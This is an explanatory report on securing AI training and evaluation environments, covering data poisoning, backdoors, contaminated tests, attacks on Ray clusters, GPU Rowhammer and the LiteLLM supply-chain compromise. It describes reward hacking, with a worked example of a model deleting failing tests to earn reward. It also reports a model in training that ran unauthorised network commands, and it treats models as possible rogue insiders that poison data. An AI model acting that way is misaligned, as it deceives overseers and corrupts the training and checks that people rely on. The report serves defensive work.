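# Securing the environments in which AI models are trained and tested

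## How AI models are trained and tested, and where the process can be corrupted

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Nobody writes out this behaviour in advance or can yet reliably determine it from the finished weights. Developers who call a model safe are therefore trusting that training went as intended and that their tests measured what they were meant to.

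The training environment consists of the machines, software, data, tasks and credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that developers use to produce a model. The evaluation environment consists of the machines, software, test questions and scoring code that they use to measure it. Securing both means preventing unauthorised changes and detecting any that get through. Most of the methods come from conventional computer security, but a failure can be harder to trace. In ordinary software, a reviewer may find a malicious line in the source code. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out, however, that poisoned training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious sign.

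### From raw data to release

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example to follow because its developers published almost everything, including the data, code, intermediate versions, training logs and final weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The larger size has 32 billion weights.

Developers begin with a data store, which holds the files the model will learn from. The Olmo team cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), removed duplicates and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it. Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models.

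In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in this text, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This runs on a compute cluster, a group of linked machines that share the work, usually with GPUs (chips that do many calculations at once). The main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-weight Olmo took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024 GPUs, including restarts after crashes. Crashes are one reason the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that moment. Checkpoints go into a checkpoint store, where each later stage of training gets its starting point.

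Training code depends on packages, ready-made pieces of software that programmers download from a registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Automated servers, called a build system, turn source code into these packages. Few training teams could read all the code in the packages they use, and that code runs with whatever access the training job has.

Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. For the Olmo 3 Think model, this took about nine days and had three parts: fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment is a task with tools and a scoring rule. The grader is the code or model that decides whether the task was completed and gives the score. In an example from Barber and Denain, who interviewed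 18 people at AI labs and environment suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, the task is to fix a bug in a code repository. The model edits the files, and the grader runs the project's tests.

When a model runs its own commands, developers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain the code that runs in it. *Sandman* (2026) describes a set-up in which an agent (a model that acts over many steps) works on a repository in one sandbox. When the agent stops, the training software extracts its changes to the code, applies them in a separate grading sandbox and runs the tests there. Any changes the agent made to the installed tools in its own sandbox are not transferred, but changes it made inside the repository still can be.

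Training involves too many attempts for people to supervise each one. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one unit of the Chinese lab DeepSeek's sandbox platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. DeepSeek uses the same platform for testing. An evaluation follows nearly the same steps as a training attempt, but the score is used to measure the model rather than update it.

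The final step is the decision to release a model. Anthropic tests snapshots from various points in training, though most published results come from the final ones. It runs most of its evaluations in-house and also considers input from outside testers in its launch decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses model evaluations, among other evidence, for its risk assessments. Results from the evaluation environment can therefore help determine whether a model is released to the public, and with which safeguards.

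### What determines the weights

One can write the finished weights W as a function of everything that went into them:

W = F(D, C, E, H, s)

Here D is the data, including any checkpoint the run starts from, C is the code with its packages and settings, E is the RL environments with their graders, and H is the hardware. The random seed, s, is a number the software uses to generate its "random" choices, such as the order of the data. The only way to work out F is to run the training, but anyone who controls one of the inputs has some control over W.

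How much control someone has over a trained model depends on which training input they can change. Someone who can set only the seed has little control, since they can only reorder the data and choose among the resulting models. Someone who can change the code can do nearly anything, including replacing the weights outright. Someone who can modify the data has an intermediate amount of control and doesn't need to change the code. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that continued the training of an earlier Olmo model on 576 data files, in an order fixed by seed 42. To replace certain passages with their own, the researchers pointed the data paths at modified files. The unmodified loading program then read either the original text or the substitute at every position.

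| System | What control of it allows |
|---|---|
| Data store | Adding, removing or altering what the model learns from |
| Package registry, build system | Running chosen code inside the training or evaluation environment |
| Compute cluster | Altering the training job, or the weights while they are in memory |
| Checkpoint store | Swapping one set of weights for another |
| RL environment, grader | Deciding which behaviour earns reward |
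| Sandbox | Letting a model reach answers, other tasks or outside systems |

The usual attack on the data store is data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data so that the model learns something the attacker chose. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. A backdoor can stay dormant through every test. Banerjee and Aarne think that cruder sabotage, which simply makes a model worse, is fairly easy to catch because the model's scores drop.

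Checkpoints carry a further risk because a model file may hold code as well as numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can put malware into model files or their metadata. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes how a custom layer in a file for Keras, a machine-learning library, can run arbitrary code when someone loads the model.

The grader's influence takes a little arithmetic to see. The training software in *Sandman* uses a method called group relative policy optimization, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the software compares their rewards. In its standard form, attempt i with reward r_i gets an advantage

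A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and the update makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a hard bug. Seven are honest and fail, with reward 0. In the eighth, the model deletes the failing test, and the grader, finding no failures, gives it 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the deletion gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest attempt about −0.4. The update pushes the model towards deleting tests and away from honest work, exactly as the mathematics requires. This is reward hacking: earning a high score or reward without doing the task as intended. The people whom Barber and Denain interviewed consistently put resistance to it first among the qualities of a good environment.

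### Corrupted models and corrupted measurements

A backdoor or a learned habit of deleting tests is a fault in the model's weights. A corrupted measurement leaves the weights unchanged but makes the score wrong, so a faulty model can pass.

Suppose a company will release a coding assistant only if at least 98% of its answers are free of a well-known security flaw, in which a program pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command. The company gives the assistant 200 tasks and runs a scanner on the answers. Thirty of the answers have the flaw, so the true result is 85%. But the scanner crashes on 27 of those thirty because it cannot parse a newer style of database code, and the scoring script counts a crash as "no flaw found". The recorded result is 197 out of 200, or 98.5%, so the company releases the assistant. A customer asks it for a login page, gets one with the flaw and puts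 it online. An attacker then types a database command into the name field and reads the customer accounts.

The model in this story had the fault all along, without anyone tampering with it, and a working test would have stopped the release. The customer will never see the line in a scoring script that led to the vulnerability in their website.

A very common way to corrupt a measurement is contamination, in which a model has access to test questions or answers, in training or during the test, and its score becomes misleading. Contamination can also mislead researchers about training methods. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which spurious rewards appeared to improve a model as much as true ones because the training data already contained the evaluation. They removed such overlaps from their own RL data for this reason. Some tasks are also used for both training and testing. The workload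 figures in *Sandman*, for example, come from 122 training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks better known as a test.

Both harms can occur together in reinforcement learning. If a grader gives a model credit even when it has deleted tests, the model will learn to delete them. If the developers then evaluate the model with that grader, or one with the same gap, the evaluation will miss the problem.

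### Attackers, suppliers, insiders and the model itself

Outside attackers can sometimes corrupt a model without breaking into the developer's network. Much pretraining data comes from the public web, so anyone can publish poisoned text and hope that a developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot know whether the text will survive filtering. They consider states the most likely to attempt a serious attack on a model's integrity, because states have both the motive and the means to go beyond publishing poisoned text and break into a developer's network.

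A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software, data or services the victim trusts. In March 2026, for example, attackers compromised releases of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. AI developers have many suppliers. They download models and datasets from public repositories and buy RL environments from specialist start-ups, in contracts that are often worth six to seven figures a quarter, according to Barber and Denain. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers in AI, warns that developers may acquire compromised models or data without knowing it.

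Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully than web data. They worry about junior engineers, who handle the training systems directly, and executives, who can often override security controls.

The model under training or test is the unusual member of this list because conventional security has no real counterpart to it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case in which a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the researchers' training servers. The researchers first suspected an outside break-in or badly configured controls on egress (outbound network traffic, and the paths by which it can leave an environment). They then used timestamps to trace the traffic to their own model, which was running commands that were not part of any task. A model can do this without malicious intent, because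 training favours whatever scores well, and that sometimes includes routes the designers forgot to close.

Models also increasingly do the work of insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists the same targets for a rogue employee and a rogue model: synthetic data, RL environments, evaluations, training code and the AI systems used as evaluators. In February 2026, Anthropic included the poisoning of future models' training data among the risk pathways it assessed for its own models.

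Accidental faults can do the same damage as an attack. If a package server goes down, agents fail tasks that they could have solved, and Huang and colleagues note that such outages corrupt both rewards and evaluation results. *Let It Flow* reports that brittle tests and vague task descriptions reward bad solutions and penalise good ones. A model trained on those scores learns from the errors whether or not anyone introduced them deliberately.

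### Integrity, least privilege, isolation and provenance

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (keeping data and systems authentic and free of unauthorised change). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality but may not affect how well the model works, while a backdoor breaches integrity even if nobody has stolen the model. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received much less attention than theft. The two concerns overlap, because an attacker who learns how a developer filters its data can write poisoned data that passes the filter, and a test becomes a poor measure of a model once its answers leak.

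Least privilege means giving each person, program or model only the access its task needs. Someone who cleans data doesn't need to overwrite checkpoints, and an agent fixing a bug doesn't need to read the reference solution. On DeepSeek's platform, agents build many of the environments in which other agents later train. Huang and colleagues give the builders and the trainees separate accounts and remove leftover files to keep answers from leaking to the trainees. Users and agents on the platform can delegate only permissions they hold themselves.

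Isolation limits what a compromised or misbehaving part can reach. DeepSeek keeps its trusted GPU servers on a separate network from the sandboxes that run model-written code, with a single gateway between them. Sandboxes built as containers start quickly but share the core of the host's operating system, while those built as small virtual machines have a stronger boundary but need more memory and time. Network rules can differ for each task, for example allowing PyPI and blocking everything else. Agents can still misuse the access they are given, and Huang and colleagues saw them use package sources to look for existing solutions.

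Provenance is a checkable record of what a model, package or dataset was made from, by whom and how. Its basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. *AIBoMGen* describes a system that records such hashes in a bill of materials for each trained model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* calls for tamper-proof tracking of all training data, so that nobody can add data without a record.

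A complete record of training is hard to keep. Banerjee and Aarne list what it might hold for every update: the weights before and after, the data batch, the random seeds, the settings and several other quantities. They expect storage to become a major bottleneck. Developers can compare a released model with a reference hash, but they have no fixed reference during training because the weights change at each step. Rerunning the job may not show whether someone tampered with it either, because large training runs seldom repeat exactly, and an auditor who gets different weights cannot easily tell tampering from chance. Comparing hashes also cannot detect poison that was in the file before anyone computed the reference hash.

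## Attacks on compute clusters that run Ray

Ray, an open-source framework from Anyscale, is widely used to divide the work of large training runs among the machines in a compute cluster. Developers also use it to prepare data, tune models and serve finished models to users. Since 2023, attackers have taken over many Ray clusters whose owners had left them open to the internet. They mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but the same access could have let them change the models on them.

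### Why access to Ray means running code

A Ray cluster has a head node, which schedules the work, and worker nodes, which do most of it. To train a model, a developer sends the head node a job, which consists of a command, such as "run this training script", and the files it needs. Ray then starts the command and spreads its parts over machines with free processors or GPUs. Developers can submit jobs through the Jobs API, which accepts them as ordinary web requests. The API uses the same network port as the dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster.

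Ray is designed to run whatever commands it receives. Ray's *Security* documentation page warns that anyone who can reach these services can run any code on the cluster, and that Ray treats a tuning experiment and the installation of malware the same way. Ray also doesn't isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other or limit what individual developers can do there. Until late 2025 it had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach the port could run code.

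### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, researchers at Bishop Fox and Protect AI, along with Sierra Haex, reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, Ray's lack of a login, was listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that Ray's lack of a login was not a vulnerability or even a bug. The company wrote that Ray exists to run code remotely and that its security boundary lies outside the cluster, so users must stop untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it and neglect their networks. It still promised one in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

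Oligo Security, a firm that studied the attacks, thought it was predictable that users would expose their clusters. Many ready-made deployment templates set the dashboard to listen on every network interface, which can open it to the internet, and Ray's own guide for Kubernetes (a system for managing containers) encouraged the same setting. Industry experts who spoke to Oligo had not heard of the Jobs API. The dispute also made the problem harder to detect, because many security scanners ignore flaws marked "disputed". The flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2023-48022*, is still marked that way.

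Anyscale and its critics agreed that an exposed cluster was unsafe, but disagreed about who should prevent the foreseeable mistake of exposing one. Anyscale's argument works for a cluster on a closed network. But a design that depends on every user closing the network needs safe defaults, and Ray's deployment guides encouraged unsafe settings.

### ShadowRay, 2023 to 2024

In March 2024, Oligo published its account of the first campaign, which it called ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the activity from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected. Security researchers considered the campaign the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure.

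Oligo counted hundreds of compromised clusters containing thousands of servers. Most of the clusters it reported to their owners already had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells on them. A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Job histories showed that attackers had also copied files of password hashes. The compromised machines held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe.

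Oligo estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It based this on the clusters it had seen, and it quoted cloud rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine. The figure gives an idea of how much hardware attackers could have reached, but it isn't an estimate of the victims' losses.

Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool that lets users check whether their clusters are exposed, but it did not change Ray's design.

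### ShadowRay 2.0, November 2025

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a second campaign by different attackers, who used the name IronErn440. The researchers found the campaign in early November 2025 but thought it might have begun in September 2024.

The attackers first sent a small test job to addresses across the internet. The job made any vulnerable server contact an address the attackers were monitoring, which showed them which servers were vulnerable. They then submitted a second job, which retrieved a list of every machine in the cluster from Ray and used Ray's scheduler to run their program on each one. Compromised clusters then searched for other exposed clusters.

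To avoid notice, the program used only about 60% of the available processors and gave its miner the name of an ordinary system service. Every 15 minutes it fetched updates from a repository on the code-hosting site GitLab. GitLab removed the repository on 5 November, and the attackers had a new one on GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked their account a week later, they opened another within two hours.

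On one set of machines with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a hidden process occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. An owner relying on the dashboard would have thought the GPUs were idle.

Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, using data from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. They don't say how many of these servers attackers had compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attacks. The growth is also uncertain, because they compare the total with "the few thousand" of the first campaign but describe the increase as tenfold in a caption, which would imply a starting point of over 20,000.

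### What the attackers did and what they could have done

The table compares what Oligo's two reports say attackers did with what the same access could have allowed.

| Target | What attackers did | What they could also have done |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and GPUs | Mined cryptocurrency and flooded other websites with traffic | Run their own training or evaluation jobs |
| Credentials | Copied password hashes and database logins | Used Hugging Face tokens to overwrite a company's published models |
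| Running jobs | Killed rival miners and some legitimate work | Changed the training code, settings or weights in memory |
| Stored files | Reached machines that held models, code and datasets | Copied or altered the data, or replaced checkpoints |

The last column depends on each cluster's permissions, but many of the clusters in the first campaign ran with full administrator rights. In the second campaign, one server was connected to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. An attacker who could write to a checkpoint store might replace the latest checkpoint and then kill the job. Long training runs crash often enough that an engineer might restart the job without investigating, and it would continue from the attacker's weights.

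Neither Oligo report documents an altered model. Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* reported that the first campaign had "led to manipulated models", but Oligo had written only that attackers could affect a model's accuracy or infect it during training.

This is fairly weak evidence that no tampering took place. Oligo worked largely from job histories, command lines and running processes, which are good places to find a miner. A replaced checkpoint might leave little trace there, and the owner could detect the change only by comparing the checkpoint with a trusted copy or hash. The attackers' motives are somewhat reassuring, though, because mining earns money on any machine, while a backdoor in a stranger's video-analysis model is valuable only to an attacker with a plan for using it.

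### CVE-2025-62593 and the limits of a private network

Anyscale had told users to keep Ray on a private network. CVE-2025-62593, a flaw made public in November 2025, could defeat that precaution. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), describes an attack that starts when a developer opens a malicious web page, or sees a malicious advertisement, in Firefox or Safari.

The attack uses DNS rebinding. The attacker's domain name first directs the browser to the attacker's server, then to an address inside the developer's network. The browser still treats both as the same site, so the page can send a job to Ray. Ray was designed to reject browser requests, which it identified by a label that browsers attach, but Firefox and Safari let a web page change that label. The job could run on the developer's computer or on a cluster elsewhere in the company's private network.

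The advisory blamed the flaw on Ray's longstanding lack of a login. A required password would have made the attack much harder, since the malicious page would not have had it. This weakens the case Anyscale made in 2023, when it worried that a login would distract users from securing their networks, because here even a user with a private network needed a login. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw and added an optional login.

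A botnet (a network of hijacked devices) tried to exploit the flaw on 24 November, before its official publication on 26 November, according to Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet*, a study for the security firm Bitsight. The attempts would have failed because the botnet left in place the label that Ray rejects.

On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. It gave federal agencies until 20 August to install the fix or stop using Ray, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. CISA did not publish details of the attacks, so it is unclear whether anyone used the flaw to reach a training run.

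### When customers share a machine

Cloud companies often run several customers' jobs on the same physical machine. Each customer, or tenant, then depends on the barriers between tenants as well as on its own security.

Containers are one barrier between customers who share a machine. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could use the flaw to break out and take full control of the host. On a shared machine, that would expose other customers' data and models, even if those customers had set up their own software correctly.

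The memory chips are another possible weakness. They store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker can use this to change data without permission to write to it. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate this on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory.

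The researchers used an NVIDIA A6000. They first worked out how a program's addresses correspond to physical rows in its memory chips. They then ran many threads in parallel, because GPU memory responds slowly to each request and refreshes its charges often, leaving little time to disturb a row. The chips also have a defence that monitors for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. To get past it, the researchers mixed accesses to the row they were hammering with accesses to decoy rows.

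They used the resulting bit flips to alter the weights of machine-learning models, and accuracy fell by up to 80%. A single flipped bit can do a lot of damage. In a common 16-bit format, five bits hold the exponent, which sets a number's scale. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the number is multiplied by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which can distort everything the model computes from it.

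This kind of attack changes the copy of the model in memory but not the checkpoint on disk, so checking the file's hash would not reveal it. Any evaluation using the altered copy would give a misleading result. *GPUHammer* showed damage on a scale that a developer would probably notice. Planting a backdoor would be much harder, because the attacker would have to choose which weights to change and flip exactly the right bits.

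Later work has made the technique more powerful. *GPUThor* (2026) reviews three follow-ups:

- GPUBreach altered the tables that control which memory a program can use, and from there gained higher privileges across the whole system.
- GDDRHammer attacked rows from both sides and produced 34 times as many bit flips.
- GeForge produced only about 1.1 times as many as *GPUHammer*.

These attacks produced only tens of bit flips per memory bank, so error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair small errors, was a sufficient defence. *GPUThor* uses less regular access patterns to attack GPUs with ECC turned on. Operators should still turn ECC on, but it now looks less safe as the only barrier between customers.

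### Controls that would have helped

Both ShadowRay campaigns depended on clusters that were reachable from the internet, so a firewall would have blocked the route that Oligo described. Blocking outbound traffic would also have cut cryptocurrency miners off from the servers that paid them. Platforms can apply such protections for their users. Red Hat, for example, builds network isolation, authentication and access control into every Ray cluster on version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform.

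**Authentication on by default.** Ray 2.52.0 added an optional login, which did not protect users who left it off. The security firm VulnCheck registered this as another flaw, *CVE-2025-34351* in the NVD catalogue, but the entry was rejected in less than a week as inconsistent with the vendor's security model. Anyscale was already planning to change the default. The Ray project now lists version 2.59 as the release that turns on the login by default for local clusters, and 2.61 as the one that does so for all clusters. Under the new default, a head node without a token (the shared password) refuses to start unless the operator has explicitly disabled the login.

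The token offers limited protection because every machine and user of a cluster shares it, it never expires, and Ray stores it in an unencrypted file by default. Anyone who steals it, for instance through a malicious package like the LiteLLM releases of March 2026, can submit jobs like a legitimate user.

On Kubernetes, Ray lets administrators give each user an account with access to particular clusters, so they can remove one person's access without changing everyone's password. Jobs within a cluster still have no reliable barrier between them, and Ray's developers recommend separate clusters for work that needs isolation. A lab could use separate clusters for experimental code, its main training run, and evaluations.

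A training job has to save new checkpoints but doesn't need to change old ones. The storage system can therefore let it add files but not overwrite or delete them, and give evaluation jobs read-only access. If a hash is recorded when each checkpoint is saved, engineers could check that nobody has replaced the checkpoint before restarting from it. This would not help if an attacker had altered the weights in memory before the job saved them.

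Giving each customer a whole physical machine is the strongest protection against flaws in shared hardware, because no other customer is on the machine to escape from a container or mount a Rowhammer attack on its memory. This costs more, especially when some of the GPUs sit idle. Virtual machines are a cheaper compromise and isolate customers better than containers do, but they don't prevent Rowhammer if two customers use the same GPU's memory. A developer could reserve whole GPUs for training runs and safety evaluations whose results will decide a release, and share GPUs for less important work.

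## The compromised LiteLLM releases of March 2026

A firewall does not protect a cluster from the packages that its users install. In March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP added malware to two releases of LiteLLM, a popular Python package. The malware stole credentials from the machines that installed those releases. One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI labs.

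### What LiteLLM does

AI companies use different formats for requests to their models. LiteLLM lets programmers write every request in one format and translates it for more than 100 models. It can run inside a single program or as a gateway, a server that passes on requests for a whole organisation. A gateway needs a key for every model provider it uses, so someone who breaks into it may get all the keys.

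PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's installs at about 15 to 20 million a week. Many users get it without choosing it because other packages install it automatically, including MLflow, which developers use to track training experiments, and OpenHands, a coding agent that researchers often run on benchmarks. Both projects moved to block the malicious versions on the day of the attack, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*.

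A gateway is also a sensitive part of an evaluation environment, because when a lab tests a model through one, every question and answer passes through the gateway's code. A malicious version could send the questions to a different model or edit the answers before the grader sees them. The March malware did neither, but it had the access needed to do so.

### From a security scanner to PyPI

The attack started with Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security that thousands of software projects run automatically in their build systems. A scanner needs broad read access, which on a build machine includes access to some credentials, so malware inside the scanner can read them too.

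In late February 2026, attackers exploited a badly configured workflow (a set of automated steps) in Trivy's code repository and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. But it didn't replace them all at once, and it later acknowledged that the attackers might have seen some of the new ones.

On 19 March, TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to move Trivy's tags. A tag on GitHub is a label for one version of the code, and anyone with enough access can point it at different code. Trend Micro reports that the group moved 76 of the 77 tags on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. Projects that used those tags requested the same version as the day before but got malware that collected credentials from the build machine. The real scan then ran and produced its usual results, so its output showed no sign of the attack.

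LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning its version, which exposed a token for publishing to PyPI, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes this only as the suspected route. The token worked from any computer, so the attackers could bypass LiteLLM's build system, and on 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub was unchanged by the attack, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code.

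The first version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC. Its malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Thirteen minutes later the attackers uploaded 1.82.8, whose malware ran every time Python started on the machine, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM. Most training code is written in Python, so a training job on an affected machine would also have triggered the malware.

### What the malware stole

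The malware searched for more than 50 kinds of secrets, including cloud credentials, database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and keys for AI models. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a new web domain with LiteLLM's name in it, so the traffic looked normal. On a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to install itself on every machine. It also left behind a program that checked every 50 minutes for new software to run.

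Deleting LiteLLM was therefore not enough. The official advisory, circulated to security specialists in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), told users to replace every credential the malware could have reached and to check the affected machines for changes.

The stolen credentials are the main threat to model integrity. An attacker with a key to a lab's cloud storage might be able to alter training data or replace a checkpoint weeks after the theft, without any malware on the lab's machines, and the storage system would record an ordinary login. When Trend Micro published its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used any of the credentials before PyPI blocked the packages.

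Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the malware by accident while testing a code editor plug-in that installed LiteLLM. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. Trend Micro thinks the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks without that bug. FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI. It also described how hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion of the problem, and how the project owner's account closed the discussion, which suggested that the attackers controlled the account (FutureSearch, 2026).

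LiteLLM said the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible, because it runs the registry and did not receive its first malware report until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) dates the deletion of the packages to 16:00 UTC at the latest.

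In that window, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, so the malicious versions made up about 46% of the expected total. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installs requested the latest version. There were fewer victims than downloads, since a build system may install the same package many times a day.

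### Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists who help OpenAI and other companies train AI models. It was reportedly worth $10 billion in October 2025. On 1 April 2026, Mercor confirmed a security incident and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The company said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were helping it investigate.

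The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed much more, saying on its website that it had hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. According to TechInformed, its samples referred to Slack messages and what looked like support tickets, and included two videos that supposedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor declined to say whether these claims were connected to the incident, or whether anyone had taken or misused customers' or contractors' data. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ would have got the data, since researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP.

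Even so, the breach seems to have been expensive for Mercor. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but that it was in talks to double its valuation and had bought another AI-training start-up.

A company like Mercor matters to integrity because labs train on its specialists' work. Hacking such a supplier can put an outsider in much the same position as an insider at the lab. An attacker who could write to the supplier's files might change some example answers or the criteria for scoring them before delivery. With a contractor's login, the attacker could submit poisoned work directly. Either way, the lab would receive the poisoned data from a supplier it trusts.

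Read access would be less dangerous but still useful to an attacker, because the instructions to contractors show what the lab's reviewers look for, and the files may include evaluation questions.

None of this is known to have happened at Mercor. Lapsus$ claimed to have copied data, not to have changed it. But a lab that buys data might struggle to rule out changes unless it had a trusted copy or a list of hashes from before the breach. Suppliers could record a hash when each specialist submits an answer and store it on a separate system, so that someone who later edits the answer cannot also edit the hash.

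### Earlier attacks, and one that followed

In December 2022, an attacker got malicious code into installations of PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training neural networks, without having to break into any of PyTorch's systems. The experimental "nightly" version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept in their own registry. The attacker uploaded a malicious package of the same name to PyPI. The standard installer gave PyPI's copy priority, so for five days people who installed the nightly version on Linux got a program that copied private keys and other files.

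PyTorch's build servers had a different weakness, which the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan described in January 2024. Outsiders can propose changes to PyTorch on GitHub, and the project's servers test the proposals automatically. Only a newcomer's first proposal needed approval. The researchers corrected a small error in the project to become contributors, and their next proposal ran their code on a build server. PyTorch did not wipe these servers after each job, so the researchers could leave a program running and take the credentials used by other people's later jobs. They gained enough access to publish altered releases of PyTorch, but reported the problem to Meta instead.

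Attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, a package for recognising objects in images, in December 2024. The project's build system inserted the names of proposed code branches into its own commands, so when the attackers submitted a branch whose name contained a command, the system ran it. This let them add a cryptocurrency miner to releases that the genuine workflow then published. A few days later they published more malicious releases with an old PyPI token that the project had not cancelled. PyPI published an analysis of the attack and now advises projects never to let text from outsiders become part of a command.

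TeamPCP returned to AI packages in May 2026. On 11 May, researchers found version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the package that connects programs to models from the French company Mistral. Mistral had never released it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the Mistral attack explains that the package downloaded and ran a credential stealer as soon as a program on Linux loaded it. The attackers named the download after Transformers, a library found on most AI research machines, so that it would attract little attention. On computers in certain regions, the malware also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file. The same campaign compromised more than 170 JavaScript packages.

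Mistral came up again in September, when someone offered code for sale. Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the company denied a new break-in and that the code looked much like material from a May leak.

| Case | Link that failed | Control that would have cut it |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | The installer accepted any package with the right name | Pinning by hash |
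| PyTorch build servers, 2024 | Servers ran outsiders' code and kept it after the job | Approval of outside code, discarding servers after use |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | The build system ran a branch name as a command | Keeping outside text out of commands |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A scanner could read a long-lived publishing token | Pinning the scanner by hash, short-lived credentials |
| mistralai, 2026 | An outsider could publish under Mistral's name | Pinning by hash, on the user's side |

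### How the controls work

Pinning a dependency by hash means recording the hash of the exact package file a project has chosen. The installer computes the hash of whatever it downloads and stops if the two differ. A project that had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 this way would not have installed either malicious version. LiteLLM's own Docker image (a ready-to-run bundle of the program and its dependencies) was not affected because it used pinned dependencies.

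A version number alone gives weaker protection than a hash. With Trivy's tags, a project could name a version and still get different code. Git, the system behind GitHub, also identifies each saved state of the code by a hash, which nobody can point to different code. PyPI recommends using hashes in build systems and warns that pip freeze, a common command for listing installed packages, records versions but no hashes.

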